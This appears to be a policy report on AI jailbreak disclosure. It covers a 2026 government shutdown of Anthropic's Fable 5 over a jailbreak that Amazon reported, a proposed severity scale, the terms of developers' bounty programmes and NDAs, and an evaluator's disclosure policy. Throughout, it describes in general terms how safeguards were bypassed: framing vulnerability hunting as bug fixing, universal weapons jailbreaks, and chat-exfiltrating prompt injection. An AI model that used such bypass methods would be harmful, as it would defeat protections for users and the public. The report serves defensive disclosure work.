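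| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic disables both models for all users. |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks, which reach an impasse by 16 June. |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic publishes its account of the jailbreak and the fix. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns. |

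The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut out Americans too. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

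The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, and a source close to the company said the government had known the release date in advance and had not objected. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises another account, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, posted on X. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

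On any of these versions, Anthropic had less than a day. Even CISA's strictest deadline for federal agencies is three days.

### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told officials, but the evidence is thin. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before they describe Jassy's calls, but they give no date or source for the notification. Their account of the calls comes from two people familiar with Amazon. Anthropic has neither contradicted their account nor confirmed the order of events. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic mentioned a report that it believed was the basis of the directive, but did not say who wrote the report or when it arrived.

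If Amazon did go to Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most two days' notice before officials heard, because the researchers were testing the released model and Jassy spoke to officials on the Thursday of the same week. None of the accounts mentions an embargo or an agreed time for a fix. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days, and Aim Labs waited about five months for Microsoft.

It is also unclear why Amazon went to the government. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy brought up the jailbreak on a scheduled call about something else and was encouraged to phone Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models were also a concern. But Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon was acting more like an outside evaluator for the government, and passing on its findings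 was part of that role.

Amazon's report was probably not the only cause of the directive. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening or Friday morning. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Coordinated disclosure does not forbid a reporter from telling the government, but the officials Jassy spoke to were not acting as coordinators. They stopped sales of the product before Anthropic had a fix. A company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model now has to consider that telling the government could cut off its own customers' access to the model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, feared that developers might similarly become less open with the government about their models.

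### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Such a request can get past a safeguard against hunting for vulnerabilities because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said Amazon's report showed that Fable 5 could find bugs in at least four programs, according to GeekWire. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

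The government has published little of its reasoning, and it did not explain the national security concern in its letter to Anthropic. Officials said in calls that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and one told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That suggests the government was worried less about the bugs in Amazon's report than about what else people could get from the model. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the publication could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

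Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same problems to weaker models, and that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested.

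This is good evidence that Amazon's particular results were harmless, but much weaker evidence about the technique. A researcher can show that a safeguard has failed without looking for the most dangerous flaw, and a careful one would avoid looking for it. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos but does not describe a test of how far it could go. Such a test would be fairly simple, because Anthropic has Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. It could collect flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, give the code to Fable 5 with Amazon's prompt, and count how many Fable 5 finds. It would also help to know how many attempts the weaker models needed and whether anyone had pointed them to the right part of the code.

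The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic, which says Fable 5's classifiers should block exploit development. In a post published after the relaunch, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. They should allow benign work, such as debugging, and many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.

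Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also has them block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the *safety margin*, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's view is that Amazon's researchers got past only the blocks in this margin. That fits the bug-finding. But the classifiers are also meant to stop exploit development, so the safeguards seem to have failed by Anthropic's own standard the one time Fable 5 wrote an exploit, even if any small model could have written the same code. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit.

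Independent specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. According to The Decoder, she called the method "Defense Oriented Prompting" and did not consider it a jailbreak. Morris said the information was far from dangerous. Moussouris's view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but nobody outside the government who is known to have read the report has publicly defended the directive.

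Much of the argument was about how broadly the jailbreak worked. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, contrasts universal jailbreaks with nonuniversal ones, which work for only one or a few prompts. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find some nonuniversal jailbreaks. It said that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. That is probably true, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks. But a narrow jailbreak can still be serious. The Treasury would have been right to worry about a prompt that worked only for finding flaws in banking software.

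On the public evidence, the report did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government may have had information it has not released.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

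In NIST's terms, this is a mitigation, because it makes one technique much less likely to work but leaves the model with the abilities that the technique drew on. Blocking 99% of attempts is also less effective against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on other defences, such as monitoring, against persistent attackers. It requires customers' data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks.

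Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, the substitute model, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a user who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same answer from it, unless its own safeguards intervene. The new classifier therefore does little to stop users from finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It helps by keeping users from applying the technique to harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, but Anthropic says the technique did not pose that risk.

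The new classifier flags more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Moussouris argued that defenders will not keep up with attackers unless AI models give them exactly the kind of help that Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 for.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this to Anthropic. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If its researchers thought so well of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed to restrict the model so urgently. They may have reached that view only after the directive, or officials may have acted without asking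 them.

A month later, the safety non-profit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This supports Anthropic's general claim about its safeguards, but the test covered reliable, harmful jailbreaks, not borderline ones like Amazon's.

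### What each side told the public

| Statement | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's letter, 12 June, obtained by the press | The restrictions and the penalties for breaking them | The security concern behind them |
| Anthropic, 12 June | The directive, the general form of the technique, and the claim that other models could do the same | Amazon's name and the exploit code |
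| Amazon's spokesperson | That governments often ask the company about security risks | Everything about the finding |
| David Sacks, 13–14 June | That a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and Amodei had refused to act | The partner's name and the evidence |
| Anthropic, 30 June | Amazon's role, the exploit code, the models it compared, the classifier's success rate | The prompts, the programs, the number of attempts, the increase in false alarms, and when Amazon reported the flaw |

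Anthropic described the technique on 12 June, more than two weeks before it announced a fix. It was taking the model offline, so nobody could use the description to attack the model until it came back with the new classifier. Describing a technique before announcing a fix would normally be reckless, because readers could try it immediately.

The missing date of Amazon's report matters more than the missing prompts because officials' main complaint was that Anthropic had not taken the report seriously. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had two days or only a few hours to consider the report before the government stepped in. One source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Either company could show how much time Anthropic had by publishing the date, which would reveal nothing about the attack.

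### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

While the models were offline, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were discussing a joint method for judging which jailbreaks were dangerous. On 30 June Anthropic outlined a method it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its main reasons were that developers had no common standard for deciding which reports to handle first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. The fuller draft that followed covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks.

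*Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain*: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
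- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? The less it takes, the higher the score.
- *Discoverability*: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? One that is already public gets the full score.

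The third axis, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill with language models, while the first, capability gain, concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak that took a prompting expert weeks to operate but produced attacks no human hacker could devise would score low on ease of weaponisation and high on capability gain. False leads also lower the capability gain. If a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out, which the model was supposed to provide.

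The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points can be understood as multiplying risks. For example, if each point on any axis doubled the danger, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be eight times as dangerous. Anthropic does not give an actual factor and calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit".

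As an exception, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. This is because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities doesn't become more dangerous by being easy to use or widely known.

An assessor may raise the computed level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; it exploits something so fundamental that a fix will take a long time; or it is materially worse when combined with another open finding. This rule is a useful restraint on a developer that dislikes the result, but it applies only after somebody has chosen the four scores.

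Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in a logging component that many Java programs contain. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a certain piece of text. In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, and the scale rates both as severe. In a third, a jailbroken model does the same thing today, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

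A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A "CJS-0" rating from June 2026 is relative to what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do that month. The baseline also rises as models improve. If each new model goes only slightly beyond its rivals, a jailbreak of it adds little to what attackers can already get, so it scores low. After ten such releases, attackers could have gained a great deal without anyone having recorded a serious jailbreak.

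Anthropic compares a jailbreak with "widely available tools", including weaker AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were widely available in July 2026, and FAR.AI could break the safeguards of each for under $300. If an assessor compares a Fable 5 jailbreak with what those models do once jailbroken, the Fable 5 jailbreak looks harmless because other companies' safeguards are weak. If the assessor counts only what those models do with their safeguards working, the score exaggerates what a determined attacker would gain. The first comparison is closer to the real risk, but it gives developers less reason to strengthen their safeguards until their competitors do.

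### Scoring Amazon's report

Apart from capability gain, Amazon's technique would score fairly high, because it worked on several programs, it took little skill, and Anthropic has described it publicly. But if Anthropic's tests are right and the weaker models did as well, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 (informational), even though the incident led the government to restrict a leading model.

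The government could have reached a different answer on the same scale. An official who believed that the technique would also find flaws that other models could not would score capability gain at 3 or 4, and the total would be high. Anthropic wrote the draft after arguing against the directive, and the rule that stops the scoring at zero capability gain turns that argument into a general principle. The principle is sensible because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. Agreeing on it in advance would not have ended the dispute on 12 June, but it would have narrowed the dispute to what Fable 5 can find with this prompt that other models cannot, which both sides could test.

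### How secrecy lowers the score

A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a "trusted reporter" keeps it confidential. If the reporter publishes it, the score rises, perhaps enough to raise the level, even though the model and the prompt are the same.

There is a good argument for considering publicity when scoring a jailbreak. A dangerous prompt is a greater threat when a whole forum has it than when two people do, and a developer with twenty reports and one team should start with those that are already public. CVSS puts publicity in a separate threat metric, so the base score stays the same when attack code appears. The CJS draft includes publicity in the main score, which gives the developer a better score if the jailbreak is secret.

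That credit may be undeserved, because nobody can be sure that only one person knows a technique. Several people independently found ChatGPT's repeated-word behaviour, and Amazon's technique was even easier to find by accident if, as Moussouris said, it consisted of ordinary questions. Anthropic's draft gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that takes months of specialist work "and/or" is confidential. A simple prompt that a trusted reporter keeps confidential therefore seems to qualify for both scores.

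It could also weaken an embargo, because a reporter who agrees to keep quiet lowers the score, which gives the developer less reason to hurry. If the embargo then runs out and the reporter publishes, the developer can correctly say that publication made the jailbreak more severe on the scale, even if the developer had done nothing to fix it in the past three months. The word "trusted" is also a problem, because Amazon would presumably qualify, while an anonymous student with the same prompt might not, and might get a higher score.

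Developers could avoid most of this by assigning each confidential jailbreak two levels, one for now and one for when it becomes public. The first would help them decide what to fix today, and the second would show how much depends on the jailbreak staying secret. For example, if the levels were CJS-1 and CJS-3, the deadline should be based on CJS-3.

### Who assigns the level

Anthropic had a lot to lose from a high grade. According to Herrera and Nolan, investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to list its shares. Other developers will have a similar interest in a low grade whenever they grade a jailbreak of their own product. The reporter may have an interest too, usually in a higher grade. Amazon's interest is unclear, because it develops its own models but has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

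This was already a problem for reporters with less influence. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, which he leads and which tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would give reporters a basis for disputing a developer's assessment, but it would not oblige the developer to accept their scores.

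For conventional software, separate published assessments partly solve this problem. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database both published the answers behind their EchoLeak scores, so anyone could see where they disagreed. The CJS draft doesn't provide for a second assessor or require developers to publish the four scores. A publication requirement would be easy to add, and a reader who saw "capability gain: 0" could then ask which models Anthropic had compared and run the test again.

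Finding a second assessor is harder. CAISI has the skills and has tested both versions of Fable 5's safeguards, but its senior officials have been moving to the White House, which was a party to this dispute. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about "significant" jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing and take part in the federal clearinghouse. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. These steps don't give anyone else a say in the level, and Anthropic will presumably judge which jailbreaks are significant.

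The draft also sets a response time only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for these as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The draft does not specify the level at which a government should consider a recall.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two systems that were developed alongside CVSS. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will soon exploit a flaw, and SSVC uses a series of questions to help an organisation decide what to do, such as whether to act at once or wait for the next update. A decision procedure like SSVC would have been more useful on 12 June than a severity score, because the government had to choose whether to leave Fable 5 online during the repair, restrict it or remove it altogether.

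In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS and reports that it grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it adds, its scope and how easily people can deploy it. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A standard shared by many companies is harder for any one of them to skew in its own favour, although the Forum's members also develop the models it would grade.

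## Jailbreak bounties and their secrecy terms

Most people who find a jailbreak can report it only by email or web form, whereas Amazon's chief executive could raise one with the Treasury Secretary. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that worked on its Grok models. His email contained screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. In an August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that xAI sent only an automated reply.

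Barton-Cooper had used the right address. xAI asks people to email jailbreaks and prompt injections to its AI safety team and to report other security flaws through a bounty programme that pays up to $20,000. Its instructions detail what a bounty report must contain and how xAI will rate it, but they give no rules for reports emailed to the safety team and don't promise a reply.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, does not appear to have responded publicly to the essay. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI asks people to report safety issues and says, "We take every report seriously." xAI may have acted on the email without telling Barton-Cooper. Newer Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better when Barton-Cooper tested them, but Barton-Cooper could not find out whether the email had contributed to the change. A reporter who cannot tell whether a report led to a fix does not know when it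 is safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear of liability, since acknowledging one creates evidence that the developer knew of a danger. That is possible, but an overworked team would also leave reports unanswered. xAI seems to have been slow to handle another report. According to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), researchers told xAI in June about an attack that steals users' chats, and it still worked on 20 August. ClawdBytes (2026) relays a similar complaint about Anthropic from a researcher called Malinor, who claims the company went 94 days without giving a useful answer to a report of a serious jailbreak. The evidence seems to be Malinor's own record.

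### What each developer accepts

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only from testers they have approved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered a reward for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

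OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety flaws, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), but it excludes jailbreaks. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. The leak in the benefits chatbot worked one time in five, so it would not have qualified.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed biological weapons information past its Constitutional Classifiers. Accepted testers get free access to a model with the current classifiers. As of May 2026, they could tell people that the programme existed and that they were in it, but they needed Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic had already fixed. Anthropic may publish anything they submit.

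Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. It launched on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne after Fable 5 returned. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. The programme pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had an open form for universal biology jailbreaks, and in May Anthropic still invited jailbreak reports by email in the rules of its general bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. But neither the page nor the rules describe what happens after someone submits a report.

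Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's security managers asking people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. Meta wants reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, including ways to extract training data, so it would presumably have accepted something like the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT. Meta has a separate form for reporting dangerous answers from its Llama models.

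| Channel | Who may report | What it accepts | Who grades | NDA | May the reporter publish or tell another developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Approved applicants | Universal biology jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Approved applicants | Universal biology jailbreaks | Anthropic, by an internal rubric | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
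| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anthropic | No | Yes to both; Anthropic and the reporter agree when to publish |
| Anthropic, open form | Anyone | Universal biology jailbreaks | Anthropic | None mentioned | No terms given |
| Google, product feedback | Any user | Unsafe or offensive responses | Google, without telling the user | None mentioned | No terms given |
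| Meta, output form | Anyone | Risky content from Llama | Meta | None mentioned | No terms given |
| xAI, safety mailbox | Anyone | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | xAI | None mentioned | No terms given |

In the last four rows, reporters are free to publish but have nobody to coordinate with. In the first two, the developer commits to looking at the report, and the reporter gives up the right to talk about it.

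### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

When Google launched its AI bounty in October 2025, it said that a reward programme was the wrong format for jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI once excluded model safety issues on similar grounds, because they were not discrete bugs it could fix directly, but it now offers $50,000 for one kind of model safety issue.

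Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports both sides. The company announced a classifier against Amazon's technique less than three weeks after the government's directive, but it had to restructure its safeguards to deal with one jailbreak that government testers found. In NIST's terms, Google is right about remediation, but a mitigation can be much quicker.

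Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* hint at another reason. They exclude harmful content generated "in your own session", where it does not affect another user's account. This exclusion resembles the strict definition of a vulnerability in SP 800-216, which concerns protecting systems and data. It fits weapons jailbreaks badly because the people at risk may not be Google's users.

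Both of Google's reasons may justify not paying a bounty, but Google could still receive the reports properly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives it offers. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but Google does not acknowledge the report. Google also has a legal complaint form, on which it warns that it may take no action. Neither has anywhere to explain how a jailbreak works, so Google's engineers would see one bad answer and have to guess the method. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it still respects coordinated disclosure, which is hard to practise through a feedback button. It could offer a form with a text box and a case number without committing to pay anyone or to fix the problem by a set date.

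FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke two models, from Google and xAI, but failed to jailbreak two from OpenAI and Anthropic, which run bounties. The bounties may have helped, but companies that pay for jailbreaks probably also spend more on classifiers, which could explain the difference.

### The case for secrecy

A universal jailbreak is often a template into which an attacker can insert any question, so using one takes far less skill than writing one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks.

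A jailbreak can stay dangerous after one developer has blocked it. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a prompt that the security company Mindgard used to get graphic images from ChatGPT and then from Grok. If the person who reports such a prompt publishes it as soon as the first developer has blocked it, attackers can use it on the second developer's model. Some vulnerable models have downloadable weights, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. An ordinary embargo ends when most users can get the fix, which may never happen for those models.

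Publishing a blocked jailbreak also gives attackers a starting point for the next one, as Dropbox's variation on the repeated-word attack showed. A developer's test questions are sensitive too, because they indicate which knowledge it considers most dangerous.

The case for secrecy is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic points out that defenders usually gain more than attackers from a published software flaw, because they learn what to fix. But defenders can't patch the human body against a pathogen whose recipe has been published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber programme to outside pressure, since it followed the government's action against Fable 5. The timing supports their explanation, but there was also a principled reason to treat the two fields differently.

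### What indefinite secrecy hides

These are good reasons never to publish a working prompt, but the NDAs cover far more than prompts. Without permission, a tester in either biology programme may not reveal that a jailbreak existed, when the developer heard about it or how long the fix took. The public therefore could not tell whether testers had sent OpenAI two universal jailbreaks in a year or forty, or whether each fix had taken a day or six months.

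The tester also gives up the freedom to publish, which is the main way to press for a fix and which CISA protects for people who report flaws to federal agencies. If the NDA has no end date, the developer can take as long as it likes to fix the flaw, and the only person outside the company who knows about the delay has agreed not to disclose it.

Jailbreaks often work on several models, which is a reason to keep them from the public but also a reason to tell other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the NDAs ambiguous on whether testers may do so. Anthropic's looks clear enough, since it bars testers from disclosing a jailbreak to anyone outside the programme, including another developer, without consent. For conventional security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers to report a shared flaw to every affected company and says Anthropic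 will never restrict such reports, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models.

Developers can pass jailbreaks to each other through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum arranged. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to it, but outsiders cannot see how often they use it.

Secrecy terms may also drive away some of the people best able to find jailbreaks. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were mostly critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One was interested in the area but thought signing an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, which is what the NDAs are meant to prevent. Nobody seems to have measured how many testers stay away,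 and a good number presumably sign for the $50,000.

### Agreements that expire or cover less

The simplest change would be an NDA that expires, perhaps 90 days after the report. That would suit many cyber jailbreaks, but a biology jailbreak prompt could then be published after the NDA expired even if it still worked on other models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements instead. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but reporters could describe their work in general terms once the developer had deployed a fix or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models were affected. This design is better for weapons jailbreaks because it withholds the details attackers need while still giving the public the information it needs.

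People will still disagree about what counts as general terms. Barton-Cooper published the success rates of the jailbreak reported to xAI and the broad, already known techniques behind it, but withheld the prompt. Even so, Barton-Cooper worried that someone might reconstruct the prompt.

Disclosing dates is much easier to agree on. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a notice such as "Universal biology jailbreak in one model, reported 3 August, mitigated 20 August, two other developers informed." 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays $500 to $15,000 for flaws in other companies' AI models, already publishes similar records. Its record of a low-severity jailbreak in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gives a disclosure date of 3 July 2025 and a publication date of 13 August 2026 (0DIN, 2026). Thirteen months is a long time for a low-severity flaw, but publishing both dates at least lets readers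 see the delay.

An agreement also needs a date after which the researcher can publish even if the developer does nothing. Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish a security flaw under the May 2026 rules of its general bounty, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no limit on the wait. A company acting in good faith will confirm within a reasonable time, but the researcher has no recourse if it does not.

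### A published rubric and a right of appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether a biology jailbreak earns the reward. Anthropic's internal rubric measures how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI's five questions give testers a clearer target, but requiring answers to all five can exclude serious jailbreaks. If a prompt gets each question answered 80% of the time, and the results are independent, it will get all five answered in only about a third of runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though an attacker would just repeat any question that failed. OpenAI may, at its discretion, pay smaller amounts for partial success.

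Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish enough of its rubric for a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak counts as high-severity. An independent expert would hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the decision in its published statistics.

Publishing a rubric carries little risk because it can define levels of detail and danger without revealing the test questions. Anthropic's draft severity scale already does this for cyber jailbreaks. The appeal is harder to arrange. The expert would have to read the dangerous answers, so the developer would want someone it had vetted, and few people can judge whether instructions for a biological weapon would work. If the developer also chose the expert, reporters would have reason to doubt the result, as some people might doubt Moussouris's view of Amazon's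 report. A panel that several developers paid for jointly would be more credible. It would probably hear few cases, because people seem to find universal jailbreaks in the best-protected models only rarely.

Publishing the overrides is also a good idea because it lets outsiders see how often a developer rejects appeals without seeing any prompts. A developer may be right to reject one appeal, but if it rejects nine out of ten, its grading should be reviewed.

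### Counting jailbreaks and timing fixes

The last proposal is to publish, for each model, how many jailbreaks people reported, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually have an independent clearinghouse publish these figures, but a developer could start by publishing its own. Anthropic has done something similar for a single event. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chats with a protected model in February 2025, and that four teams shared $55,000 for their jailbreaks.

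The number of chats is as useful as the number of winners, because a count of jailbreaks depends on how hard people looked. Suppose one developer has 400 testers who each spend 20 hours and find eight jailbreaks in total, while another has 20 testers who also spend 20 hours each and find two. The first developer has four times as many jailbreaks, but its testers needed an average of 1,000 hours to find each one, compared with 200 for the second developer's testers. Without the hours, the developer that invited more scrutiny would look worse, and the easiest way for it to improve its statistics would be to shrink its bounty.

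Repair times can mislead in a similar way. If a developer fixes six jailbreaks in ten days each and leaves four open for 200 days, the median repair time is ten days because it leaves out the open reports. The developer should therefore also publish the age of every open report, much as CISA asks agencies how many reports have been open for more than 90 days. It should also state what it means by "fixed". For most jailbreaks this will be a mitigation, so the date of the latest retest and the share of attempts that still got through would be more informative than the word "fixed".

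A developer could publish totals without identifying any flaw. Anthropic already has a public dashboard that gives totals, as of 2 November 2026, for the vulnerabilities Claude finds in other people's software. It could publish similar figures for the jailbreaks people find in Claude.

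## Transluce's disclosure policy for independent evaluators

In the biology bounties, the developer decides when a tester may talk about a jailbreak, whereas Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has written its own rules for disclosing the flaws it finds. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (27 August 2026) normally gives developers up to 60 days' notice of a security vulnerability. For behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, Transluce decides case by case whether to tell the developer before the public.

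### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote the policy to meet *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), a standard it had helped to create. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025.

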